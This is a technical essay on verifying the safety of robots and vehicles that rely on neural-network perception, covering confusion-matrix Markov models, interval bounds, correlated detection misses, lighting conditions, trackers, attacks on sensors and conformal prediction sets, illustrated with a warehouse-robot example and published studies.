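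Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warehouse robot's detector processes 1,000 images of a person who is near. The check passes on 900 of them, and the detector misses the person in 9 of those. The check fails on the other 100, and the detector misses the person in 30 of those. If the safety logic ignores the check and selects RUN whenever the detector reports that the aisle is clear, it selects RUN for 39 of the 1,000 images. If it also requires the check to pass, and otherwise selects SLOW, it selects RUN for only 9. But the robot then also goes slowly whenever the check fails in an empty aisle.

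DeepDECS finds such rules automatically. The designers first model the robot as if perception were perfect, leaving the controller's decisions open. The method then adds the perception errors and searches for decisions that meet the stated requirements, such as a probability of at least 0.75 that the robot completes its mission without a collision. Among the decisions that qualify, it looks for the best compromises between goals such as speed and energy use. Calinescu and colleagues applied it in simulation to a robot that carries goods between two places and to a system that keeps a driver attentive in a partly automated car. In the robot example they treat collisions as undesirable but not catastrophic, which suits a method that limits how often collisions happen.

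They also prove that adding another check never makes the best achievable controller worse, because the controller can always ignore the extra result. However, the proof assumes that the probabilities in the matrices are exact, and Calinescu and colleagues note that this holds only as the test set grows without limit. With a real test set, each extra check spreads the same images over twice as many matrices. TaxiNet's data include 398 images of an aircraft far to the left, so two checks would leave about 100 for each matrix on average, and far fewer for a rare outcome.

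Later work makes the tables more specific or more current, which requires more data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table for each environment condition. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) uses the measured uncertainty of an updated network to compute a new controller while the robot is operating.

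### Counting the errors that affect the decision

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) introduced the idea of turning a confusion matrix into a Markov chain. In its example, a car approaching a crosswalk must stop in the last cell before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop otherwise. The probability that the car moves from one state to another is the sum of the probabilities of all the perception reports that would make the controller choose that move.

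Badithela and colleagues found that the highest recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, doesn't always give the best chance of meeting the whole requirement. Engineers often tune a detector for high recall to improve safety, but this usually produces more false alarms, and a car that stops for nothing also violates the requirement. If the requirement only forbade hitting pedestrians, false alarms would delay the car but would not count as failures.

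*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter that builds on this work, examines what the matrix should count. It uses a LiDAR detector and data from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving scenes. Within 10 m of the car, the detector correctly reported 1,849 of 2,907 pedestrians (64 percent). A planner will brake for a group of pedestrians if the detector reports any member, so the chapter also counts whether the detector correctly reports that a zone contains a pedestrian. It did so in 373 of the 520 cases where a zone contained pedestrians and no other obstacles (72 percent).

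But when the whole ring around the car is one zone, detecting a pedestrian behind the car makes up for missing one in front. When the chapter divides the ring into patches about as wide as a car, the share falls to 65 percent. This choice also changes the calculated chance of stopping correctly in the simulated example. The cells of the matrix therefore have to match the distinctions the safety logic makes.

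The calculation also works backwards, from a safety target to a requirement on the detector. For a crosswalk d road cells away, the chapter derives a perception contract that sets the minimum detection rate for pedestrians at 1.02 − 0.063d, or about 96 percent at a distance of 1 and 64 percent at 6. The example's safety targets are low, requiring the car to behave correctly only about 40 percent of the time at a distance of 6. The chapter acknowledges that its calculated probabilities fall far short of the one failure in a million or a billion that people often expect of such systems. It attributes this partly to the use of a single sensor and the lack of tracking, which would carry a detected pedestrian over from one frame to the next.

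### Errors that never appeared in the data

Verifying a failure probability of one in a million requires error rates of similar precision, which a test set of ordinary size can't provide. In 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, TaxiNet never classified one as pointing right, so the Markov chain gives this error a probability of zero. But if the true rate were 0.14 percent, the chance of seeing no such error in 2,101 independent images would be (1 − 0.0014)^2,101, or about 5 percent, so the data can't exclude that rate with 95 percent confidence. At ten images a second, a rate of 0.14 percent would mean one such error about every 70 seconds.

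If perception makes no errors on n independent images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million error-free images.

How much this matters depends on what the error leads to. Replacing zero with 0.14 percent raises the probability of a heading failure within two decisions only from 0.0098 to 0.0099, because nearly all of that risk comes from the other side. But for an aircraft that has already turned left by mistake, the risk at the next decision rises from 0.00004 to about 0.0009, more than twentyfold.

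Rates of common errors are less uncertain. The 211 errors in 1,972 images give an error rate between 9.4 and 12.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If only this rate varies, the probability of a heading failure lies between 0.0086 and 0.011.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to combine the uncertainty of all the entries into one interval for the whole system. FACT could not get beyond a run-length setting of N = 4 within two hours, while PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for N = 30. In the published code, N = 4 allows only three steering decisions.

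Even then, the researchers had to leave out every error that did not occur in the data. In a smaller test with N = 3, including these errors increased the computing time from 6 to 141 seconds and hardly changed the interval. That agrees with the small change from 0.0098 to 0.0099, but leaving them out may not always be safe. In a better system, where common errors no longer cause failures, they could make up most of the remaining risk.

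### One probability for a whole cell

Another fault is that a detector's accuracy varies within a cell, which more images don't fix. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, illustrate this with an artificial detector whose true accuracy they chose. As a car approaches a stationary obstacle, the probability of detecting it in one frame rises from 18 percent at 50 m to 62 percent at 30 m.

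If a model treats these 20 m as one cell and the images are spread evenly over it, the average detection rate is 39 percent. The modeled chance of two misses in a row is then 0.61², or 37 percent, everywhere in the cell. At 50 m the true chance is 67 percent, so the model overestimates the chance of early braking. At 30 m its estimate of two misses in a row is too high. Testing on more images would make the average more precise but would not correct these errors.

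### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Cleaveland and colleagues fix both faults by replacing each probability with a range, which produces an interval Markov decision process. The model checker then computes the lowest and highest probability of safety over all values in these ranges and every nondeterministic choice in the model.

As an example, take 1,000 images of an obstacle, spread evenly over distances from 0 to 50 m, and the artificial detector. The method has four steps:

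1. Divide the distances into cells. With a width of 5 m there are ten cells of 100 images each. Suppose that in the cell from 30 to 35 m the detector finds the obstacle in 56 of the 100.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each cell. It leaves out only those detection rates under which a count as high as 56, or as low as 56, would be very unlikely. Its advantage over simpler formulas is that it never contains the true rate less often than promised.
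3. Set the confidence so that all ten intervals are right together. The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of the ten separate chances, a rule called the union bound. For 95 percent confidence overall, each interval may therefore be wrong with a chance of 0.5 percent. At that level, the interval for the example cell runs from 42 to 70 percent.
4. Widen each interval to allow for variation within the cell. To estimate the variation, fit a smooth S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to all the data. If the curve falls from 62 percent at 30 m to 50 percent at 35 m, extend the interval by 12 percentage points at both ends. It then runs from 29 to 82 percent.

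The theorem is that, with the chosen confidence, here 95 percent, the real system's probability of safety lies between the lowest and highest values the checker computes. The proof has two parts. First, if the interval contains the cell's average detection rate, and no point in the cell differs from that average by more than the amount the interval is widened, then the widened interval contains the rate at every point in the cell. Second, if that is true of every cell, and the model of the controller and motion includes everything the real ones can do, then the combined model includes the real system.

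The theorem assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much within each cell as the real detector does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this assumption largely held in their experiments, and they leave its theoretical study to future work. It could fail badly in a warehouse where a lamp shines into the lens at 7 m, so that the detector works well at 6 m and 8 m but poorly in between. A logistic curve can't represent that dip because it only rises or only falls. The fitted curve would be nearly flat there, the widening would be small, and the theorem would no longer apply.

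### The size of the cells

Small cells contain few images, which makes the Clopper–Pearson intervals wide. Their larger number also means that each interval needs a higher confidence. In large cells the detector's accuracy varies more, so the intervals need more widening. The table applies the method to the artificial detector, for a cell centred on 35 m, where its accuracy changes fastest. The figures are percentage points on either side of the estimate:

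| Cell width | From limited data | From variation in the cell | Total, 1,000 images | Total, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 33.7 | 2.5 | 36.2 | 14.2 |
| 2 m | 24.0 | 5.0 | 29.0 | 12.8 |
| 5 m | 14.2 | 12.4 | 26.6 | 16.9 |
| 10 m | 9.3 | 24.5 | 33.8 | 27.4 |

The best of these widths is 5 m with 1,000 images and 2 m with 10,000. Keeping the 5 m cells for the larger set would waste much of the new data. Smaller cells also give the model checker more states to search. Choosing a cell size is harder when accuracy depends on several quantities, such as distance, angle and lighting. Dividing each of these into ten parts gives 1,000 cells, so 10,000 images would provide an average of only ten images per cell.

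In tests with the artificial detector, Cleaveland and colleagues found that the full method's range contained the true probability of safety at every cell width, though it became very wide for large cells. Without the widening, the range contained the true value only when the cells were very small. Using 70 percent of the computed widening was still enough in this example, so the full amount may be more cautious than necessary.

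### The braking test in CARLA

A harder test used the driving simulator CARLA and YOLO11, a widely used image network. The car brakes lightly or fully depending on its speed and its distance from a parked car, but only in frames where the network detects the parked car. Cleaveland and colleagues measured the network's accuracy on 181,000 frames from 500 drives, which started about 210 m away and held a constant 6 m/s. They measured safety in another 500 drives, which started 50 m away at 20 m/s with the braking system in control. The car crashed in 330 of these, so the true crash probability lies between 62 and 70 percent with 95 percent confidence.

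A braking system that crashes two times in three is useless on a road but convenient for checking a prediction, because 500 runs are enough to measure its crash rate well. They compared four models of perception:

| Model of perception | Did its range contain the true value? |
|---|---|
| Full interval method | Yes, at every cell width |
| Intervals without the widening | Only with small cells |
| One estimated probability per cell | Never |
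| Uncertainty of the fitted curve alone | Not with small cells |

The model with one probability per cell is the confusion-matrix approach of Badithela and colleagues. It still produces a range, because the model of the car's motion leaves some choices unspecified, but here the range was wrong at every width.

The fitted curve failed with the real network, although it had been almost perfect with the artificial detector, which followed a logistic curve exactly. The uncertainty of a fitted curve covers which logistic curve is right, but not the possibility that a real network follows another kind of curve.

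This is good evidence that single estimates can mislead and that the widening is necessary, but weaker evidence that the 95 percent guarantee is reliable. All the cell widths used the same frames and the same 330 crashes, with one obstacle, one starting distance and one starting speed. The full method therefore passed one test at several settings, and a very wide range passes such a test easily.

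### Frames, drives and speed

The Clopper–Pearson formula requires independent samples, and frames from one drive are not independent. In the CARLA data the frames are about 0.6 m apart, so a drive contributes eight or nine frames to each 5 m cell, all showing the same parked car from nearly the same position. If the network misses the car in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would carry as much information. For n frames in groups of m, it is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between frames of the same group. A 5 m cell holds about 4,300 frames:

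| Correlation within a drive | Effective sample size | Interval wider by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,300 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 500 | 2.9 |

Cleaveland and colleagues don't report the correlation, so the correct row is unknown. A simple remedy is to pick one frame at random from each drive for each cell, which leaves 500 samples that are independent if the drives are. If the network detected the obstacle in all 500, the data would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as 0.6 percent, compared with 0.07 percent if all 4,300 frames counted as independent.

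The same caution applies to TaxiNet. Suppose the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left came from 20 taxi runs, and the images within each run were so alike that each run amounted to one sample. Finding no errors would then be consistent with an error rate of up to 14 percent, a hundred times the earlier figure. A report on such data should therefore give the number of runs as well as images.

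Another weakness of the CARLA test is that the accuracy data come from drives at 6 m/s, whereas the braking runs started at 20 m/s. In the theorem, the state of the car includes its speed, so the detection rates must be right for every speed that occurs. Data from a single speed support this only if speed doesn't affect the network's accuracy. On a real car it may well do so, because images blur at higher speeds and hard braking tips the camera forward. A braking car also records more frames in the part of a cell where it is slowest, while a car at constant speed records them evenly across the cell.

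For the warehouse robot, engineers could avoid much of this problem by recording test data while the robot drives as it will in use, with the safety logic on and at every speed from standstill to 1.5 m/s. They would then need to divide the data into cells by speed as well, and record enough separate drives for each cell.

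## Errors that a finite-state model of perception leaves out

A Markov chain can underestimate the risk of a collision by a factor of thousands even when every entry in its confusion matrix is accurate, because it draws a fresh error in every frame, with a probability that depends only on the robot's cell. Real errors also depend on the previous frames, the light, the perception software's memory and things missing from the test set. Engineers have to change the structure of the model to account for these, since more drives and smaller cells only make the entries more accurate.

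### Two detectors with the same confusion matrix

Suppose the warehouse robot's detector misses a nearby person in 10 percent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. Suppose instead that a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9, because a jacket that blends into the shelves in one frame usually still blends in 0.1 s later. The probability of five in a row is then 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.0656, more than 6,000 times as high.

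Both detectors have the same confusion matrix. In 10,000 frames of a near person, each of them will on average miss the person in 1,000 and find the person in 9,000, and the matrix contains nothing else. A larger test set would confirm the 10 percent more precisely, but it would not help to tell the detectors apart. For that, engineers have to keep the frames in order and count what follows a miss:

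| | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames with a miss | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of a miss after a detection | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| Probability of a miss after a miss | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average length of a run of misses | 1.1 frames | 10 frames |
| Probability of five misses in a row | 0.00001 | 0.0656 |
| Probability of six misses in a row | 0.000001 | 0.0590 |

The perception contract with the 4.82 m trip distance tolerates five misses in a row. In the worst case, the detector has only six frames to report an approaching person, and if the detector misses the person in all six, the robot stops too late. This happens in one approach in a million if misses are independent, but in one in 17 if they are persistent. To reduce the rate for persistent misses to one in a million, the robot would have to tolerate 110 misses in a row. That requires a trip distance of 37.4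 m, so the robot would stop for almost anyone in the same aisle.

Interval Markov decision processes don't solve this problem by themselves. Cleaveland and colleagues let the detection rate vary within a range, but in their equations each report depends only on the current image. If the miss rate can vary from 0.05 to 0.15, the highest possible probability of five misses in a row is 0.15⁵ = 0.00008. To include the persistent detector, the range has to run from 0.011 to 0.9, which raises that probability to 0.9⁵ = 0.59, nine times the true value.

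Without an assumption about how misses depend on each other, single-frame tests support only a weak bound. Five misses in a row can't be more likely than one miss, so their probability is at most 0.1. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, also notes that hazards depend on sequences of errors, while perception components work frame by frame. In its approach, engineers state a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. Multiplying the miss rates is one such formula, but it is valid only if misses are independent.

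### Runs of misses in real detectors

A learned detector's errors are likely to persist from one frame to the next. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that a detector will make consistent errors on very similar inputs, such as the same object seen twice in the same surroundings. In their example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, a LiDAR detector loses a car for three time steps and then finds it again. They think the likely causes are the car's distance and its black surfaces, which absorb laser light, and neither changes much between frames.

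*Following the Flow* (2026) measured such gaps for detectors that find small objects with an event camera. For each target, it recorded the longest run of misses as a share of the time the target was present. The existing detectors in the comparison often responded in short bursts, with few detections in between.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) studied how such gaps affect driving. They connected Apollo, an open-source driving program, to a simulator and replaced its perception with a two-state Markov chain that switched between detecting and missing the vehicle ahead. They varied the overall detection rate and the average time in each state (up to 10 s). Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75 percent. The length of the longest gap mattered much more,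 and with short gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

The researchers had chosen those gap lengths themselves. In a later study, *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) estimated them from real recordings. They ran Apollo's perception software on the 1,000 scenes of nuScenes and divided the car's surroundings into 30-degree sectors and 10 m rings. For each combination of sector, ring and one of four visibility levels, they estimated how often a miss follows a miss and how often it follows a detection. Where a combination had little data, they smoothed its values towards those of its neighbours.

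Researchers ran each of nine simulated experiments 500 times. With a camera alone, the car came within 1 m of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2 percent of runs. With LiDAR alone, or with all sensors together, it never came that close. The camera-based system placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the software didn't foresee the collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this error, because the camera-based system detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did.

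The recordings are too coarse for the warehouse robot, though. nuScenes has two labelled frames per second, so the fitted chain can't represent gaps shorter than half a second, and the robot's six critical frames last only about that long. In the study, any detection within 10 m of the true object also counted as a match, which is generous for a pedestrian.

### A hidden state for a blinded detector

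The simplest fix is to add the detector's last result to each state of the Markov chain. The chain then has one miss rate for frames that follow a miss and another for frames that follow a detection, and it correctly gives 0.0656 for the persistent detector. This doubles the number of states, but the same kind of data is enough as long as the recorded frames are still in order.

A Markov chain that remembers only the last detection result can underestimate long runs of misses when misses have several causes. Suppose low sun blinds the detector for 20 frames at a time on average, and for 5 percent of all frames. In the other frames, the detector misses a person with probability 1/19, independently each time. The overall miss rate is then 10 percent, and a miss follows a miss with probability 0.504. The chain gives ten misses in a row a probability of 0.1 × 0.504⁹ = 0.0002. The true probability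 is 0.032, about 150 times as high, because low sun causes almost all of the long runs.

Adding a hidden "blinded" state to the model corrects this. The detector misses everyone in the blinded state, and misses people rarely and independently in the working state. Engineers can estimate how often each state begins and ends from labelled sequences, using standard methods for hidden Markov models. The model checker handles the hidden state like any other part of the system.

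The robot's safety logic can't read the hidden state, so it has to keep following the reports. Software can't yet reliably infer blindness from the network's internal activity. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that attempts this for three-dimensional object detection. The monitor worked better with eight frames than with one, but when set to catch 95 percent of failures, the eight-frame version still raised an alarm in 77 percent of the cases without a failure.

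Motro and Ghosh put the hidden state into a tracker, a program that joins detections from successive frames into one moving object. Each tracked object gets an extra property, "detectable", which can change over time. In their KITTI example, the tracker is 99.9 percent sure that the car exists before the detector loses it. A standard tracker that treats each miss as independent, with probability 0.05, lowers this after three misses to

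0.05³ × 0.999 / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) = 0.11.

With the extra property, the first miss is still surprising but the next two are much less so, and the probability that the car exists stays at 0.875. The standard tracker might discard a car that is still in the vehicle's path. Motro and Ghosh tested the change with three detectors on KITTI and report a notable improvement for each.

False alarms also persist, and a robot that stops for them can make them last longer. Motro and Ghosh expect most false detections to come from stationary features seen from a particular angle. If a coat on a hook looks like a person from where the warehouse robot has stopped, it will still look like one in the frames that follow. In a model with independent errors, the robot would move again after about a second, but the real robot might wait until someone moves the coat. To check that the robot gets its work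 done, engineers therefore also need a state in the model for lasting false alarms.

### Light, weather and floor surface

Misses often persist because of a condition that the model doesn't include. Suppose low sun shines into the warehouse 10 percent of the time, and the detector misses a person in 55 percent of frames then and 5 percent otherwise. The pooled rate is again 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1. Even if misses are independent within each condition, the probability of five in a row is 0.1 × 0.55⁵ + 0.9 × 0.05⁵ = 0.005, about 500 times the pooled estimate of 0.1⁵. While the sun is low, the probability is 0.05.

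A hidden condition can also affect several parts of the robot at once. A wet floor reflects the lamps, which may confuse the detector, and it also weakens braking, so the robot needs more room to stop when it is more likely to miss someone. A model with separate averages for perception and braking would treat these two problems as independent.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* measured the effect of light on TaxiNet by dividing the test images into bright and dark. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 percent of the bright images and 54 percent of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight in the dark images, TaxiNet reported it as centred but pointing left 621 times and correctly 499 times. In the bright images, the figures were 44 and 964.

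The method builds one Markov chain per condition and then joins the results. A scenario is a fixed number of steps in one condition, here 20. For each starting state, the model checker computes the probability of failing during the scenario and the probability of surviving in each possible end state. The probability of failing in two successive scenarios is then the probability of failing in the first, plus the probability of reaching each end state multiplied by the probability of failing from there in the second. This is matrix multiplication, so a longer sequence needs no further model checking. The table assumes that the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9, and gives the worst case over all such starts:

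| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled data | Pooled data | 0.307 |

The pooled model overestimates the risk tenfold in bright light and underestimates it by almost half in the dark. More seriously, it doesn't show the developers where the problem is.

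Engineers often don't know the order of environmental conditions in advance, so the method includes a proof rule that covers any order. They look for a constraint on the starting probabilities under which every scenario fails with probability at most ε, and which the surviving runs satisfy again at the end. The constraint then holds at the start of the next scenario, so k scenarios in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light only, the rule works with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.096 for ten scenarios. When the light may change freely between scenarios, the published example uses ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.97 for ten scenarios. This bound is correct but too loose to be of much use.

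The second case study is a simulated model car from the F1Tenth racing competition, which steers by 21 LiDAR distances. Its conditions are the segments of the track. The proof shows that the car never fails on straight segments, however many follow each other. From a good starting position, it fails in at most 6.9 percent of runs with four right turns but in up to 33.8 percent with four left turns. The developers could therefore allow clockwise tracks first and improve the network for left turns. According to the paper, however, its models are too coarse for the absolute figures to mean much.

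For the warehouse robot, this is the best available repair when someone can list the relevant conditions, but it has limits. The race car's controller can always identify its current segment, whereas a robot may fail to detect that the floor is wet. The method also treats the conditions as separate, with nothing between bright and dark. Within each scenario it still assumes independent errors, so the model may also need a blinded state. Dividing the data by condition leaves less for each one. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which tested LiDAR car detectors, the results for rain come from only 24 recorded scenes.

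### Trackers and networks with memory

A confusion matrix describes detection in single images, but many robots act on the output of a tracker, which combines detections from successive frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines a system whose tracker retains a car through eight missed detections and drops it after the ninth. After five more misses, the vehicle crashes into the car, which is standing in the road. With a miss rate of 0.1, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴ if misses are independent and 0.025 if each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9.

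The same image can lead to different behaviour depending on whether the tracker has counted seven misses or eight, so the counter must be part of the model's state. This makes the model up to ten times larger, which a model checker can usually handle. A hand-written tracker is ordinary code, so engineers can verify it together with the safety logic.

A tracker also uses its memory to estimate speed, and interruptions can destroy that estimate. In another experiment by Piazzoni and colleagues, the software detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, but with some probability it mistook the pedestrian for a new object. As this probability approached 0.5, the software could no longer estimate where the pedestrian was going, and the car didn't brake. Frequent short interruptions were dangerous here, although they had done less harm than rare long ones in the car-following experiment. Someone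 who judged perception only by its longest gap could approve a system that fails for people who step into the robot's path.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found a similar effect in simulated highway driving. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 s, 27.3 percent of the runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected. Braking began 0.6 s late on average. The same delay would reduce the warehouse robot's separation by 1.86 m.

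Errors can also grow as they pass through later stages of the software. In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues tested a chain of three modules that detect vehicles, track them and predict their paths. In one example, they removed 15 LiDAR points from the front of a car in a single frame. The detector still found the car, but its estimate of the car's heading changed by almost 180 degrees, and the prediction module predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. A confusion matrix that counts only detections and misses would record this frame as correct.

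Recurrent networks, which pass a list of numbers from each frame to the next, are harder to model than trackers. The list can contain hundreds of values whose meaning nobody knows, so engineers can't divide it into a manageable number of cells. Mitra and colleagues note that many verification methods treat perception as stateless, and they leave models of how perception behaves over time to future work. For now, the most practical approach is to treat the detector and its memory as one component and state a contract for its output over time, such as "reports every near person within 0.6 s". Engineers can test this on complete encounters without knowing what the memory contains.

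### When the images change after the tests

Every probability in the Markov chain describes the mix of images in the test set. The analysis assumes that this mix never changes, an assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues call challenging but important to relax. For example, engineers who recorded all their data in bright light would have calculated a 3 percent risk of failure for an aircraft whose risk in the dark was 55 percent. A confidence interval would not have revealed the error, because it covers only the uncertainty from sampling the same mix of images.

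Distribution shift has many causes in a warehouse, such as new uniforms, a repainted floor or a scratched lens. Moving from simulation to reality is another, and Mitra and colleagues point out in their survey that labelled data are plentiful in simulation but expensive to collect in the real world. Updating the network has a similar effect, because the old confusion matrix describes a network no longer in use. According to the same survey, carrying a proof over from one version of a network to the next is still an open problem.

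Engineers can include a limited amount of shift in the model. Suppose 5 percent of the images in use are of a kind missing from the test set, and the detector misses the person in all of them. The miss rate then rises from 0.1 to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.145. If the new images come in long runs, the probability of five misses in a row rises much more, from 0.00001 to about 0.05. The calculation also depends on the 5 percent figure, which someone has to justify without data from future use.

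It is therefore better to keep measuring the miss rate, which the operator could do by saving one random frame from each encounter with a person and having someone label it. If the true miss rate were still 10 percent, the chance of finding 20 or more misses in 100 such frames would be about 0.2 percent, so a doubled rate would soon be noticeable. Detecting a rise from one miss in a million frames to one in ten thousand would take far more frames.

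Software that recognises unfamiliar images can help, but a detector may handle an unfamiliar image easily and struggle with a familiar one. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) raise this objection in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* and train a monitor to predict missed people directly. Their detector found only 64.3 percent of the people in a standard photo collection, even without distribution shift.

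### Deliberate attacks

A miss rate of 0.1 applies to images that occur by chance. Someone who wants to avoid detection can look for an appearance or position that the detector misses and keep it for as long as they like. The probability of a miss is then close to 1 in every frame, regardless of the miss rate in the confusion matrix.

Delecki and colleagues show that deliberately chosen disturbances can cause failures more often than random ones, although they studied weather, not attacks. They added simulated rain to 123 driving scenes recorded in clear weather and looked for sequences of disturbances that would make the tracking or the predicted path badly wrong. In heavy rain, a random search found failures in 25.1 percent of cases and a guided search in 51.2 percent. In lighter rain, the figures were 22.1 and 31.7 percent. The guided search favoured likely disturbances, a restriction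 that an attacker doesn't have.

To model an attack, engineers let an attacker choose when perception misses an object, instead of giving the miss a probability, and the model checker computes the worst case. The result depends on the limits they set on the attacker, and each limit needs its own evidence. For example, they might assume that the attacker can deceive the camera but not the laser scanner. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* concerns attacks on the laser scanner. In its simulations of stop-and-go traffic, perception errors that hid the vehicle ahead raised the share of runs with less than 1 m of clearance from 2.3 to 34.6 percent.

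Local robustness proofs cover only small changes to an input, so they offer little protection when a person wears a different jacket. Controlling who can enter the warehouse may reduce the risk more than any change to the perception network.

### Objects that have no state

The warehouse model has states for people who are clear, far or near, but none for a dog, a rolling drum or a load sliding off a shelf. The 2020 model by Piazzoni and colleagues is similarly limited to two classes of object, vehicles and pedestrians. Such a model can also leave out some people. If the annotators labelled only standing people, someone who has fallen on the floor doesn't count as a person in the test, and the detector can miss them without a recorded error. Learned predicates in the safety rules have the same gap.

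If an error never appears in n images, engineers can still calculate an upper limit of about 3/n on its rate. They can't do this for a state missing from the model, because it has no images to count.

Engineers can repair the model by adding an "other object" state in which the detector may report anything. The model checker will then find a collision, because the detector can report "clear" when such an object is in front of the robot. Engineers can remove the collision by adding a sensor that needs no labels, such as a laser scanner that stops the robot for any obstacle.

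They also need to know how often other objects occur, which can be roughly estimated with a rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a log of 2,000 independent encounters contains six kinds of object that each appeared only once, the probability that the next encounter involves a new kind is about 6/2,000, or 0.3 percent.

### Assuming the worst at every step

All these repairs add detail to a model that may still be incomplete. The alternative is to drop the probabilities and return to the all-permitting abstraction, in which the detector may report anything in every frame. This abstraction is sound even with persistent misses, changes in lighting, a tracker that remembers earlier frames, and attacks. It also covers unknown objects, provided that the model has a state for them.

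If the model sets no limit on the detector's misses, a robot that relies on a camera alone can be proved safe only if it stands still. A perception contract, such as at most five misses in a row, makes it possible to prove safety while the robot moves. But someone then has to show that the detector meets the contract, and tests on single frames can't do that.

It is more useful to combine the two approaches. Engineers can use probabilities for what they have measured in sequences and let an adversary choose the rest. The rule for joining scenarios already works this way, since errors within a scenario are random but the order of the scenarios is arbitrary. In the warehouse, the adversary could choose when a run of misses begins, and the measured probability of 0.9 that another miss follows would determine how long it lasts. If the run begins at the first of the six critical frames, an approaching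 person goes unseen in all of them with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Capping the speed at 0.5 m/s while keeping the 4.82 m trip distance increases the number of critical frames to 17 and lowers the probability to 0.9¹⁶ = 0.19, which is still far too high.

A detector with such persistent misses needs a second sensor. If a laser scanner fails to stop the robot in one approach in 10,000, and its failures are independent of the detector's, the probability of a late stop falls from 0.59 to 0.00006. Dust can blind the camera and the scanner at the same time, so the model needs a state in which both fail.

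## Acting on a set of possible states while the robot runs

A detector can report every state that it can't rule out, such as "clear or far", so that the robot can choose only actions that are safe in all of them. If the detector reports only "clear", the safety logic can't tell a doubtful case from an obvious one. Reporting a set helps only if the set usually contains the true state. Conformal prediction builds such sets from labelled examples, and it works for any network.

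### A prediction set from ten images

Most image networks give each possible answer a number between 0 and 1. These numbers add up to 1 and look like probabilities, but they are often badly wrong. Conformal prediction corrects for this by checking the numbers against images whose true state is known.

Suppose engineers have ten such images from the warehouse, none of which they used in training. They proceed as follows:

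1. Score each image as 1 minus the number that the network gave to the true state. A high score means that the network came close to ruling out the truth.
2. Sort the scores. Here they are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.85.
3. Choose a coverage, the share of sets that should contain the true state. Multiply it by the number of images plus one, and round up. For 80 percent, 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.62. For 90 percent it is the tenth, 0.85.
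4. For each new image, report every state whose score is no higher than the threshold.

A new image arrives, and the network's best single answer is "clear":

| State | Network's number | Score | In the 80% set? | In the 90% set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.43 | 0.57 | Yes | Yes |
| Far | 0.39 | 0.61 | Yes | Yes |
| Near | 0.18 | 0.82 | No | Yes |

For 95 percent coverage, the rule requires the eleventh score, but there are only ten, so the set has to contain all three states for every image. A useful set requires at least 19 calibration images for 95 percent coverage, 99 for 99 percent, and 199 for 99.5 percent.

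### What the percentage promises

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) justify the guarantee with a ranking argument in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. If the new image comes from the same source as the ten old ones, its true state's score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined order. The probability that it is no higher than the ninth-lowest old score is therefore at least 9/11, or about 82 percent. The argument requires only that the images be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The network doesn't have to be accurate, though a poor one produces larger sets.

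The 82 percent is an average over all images and is not guaranteed for any particular state. If people are near in 10 percent of the images, a detector whose sets always leave out "near" when someone is near can still have 90 percent coverage. Engineers can fix this by setting each state's threshold using only images of that state. But the guarantee for near people is still an average over all images of near people, so the sets may leave out "near" whenever the person is wearing a grey jacket.

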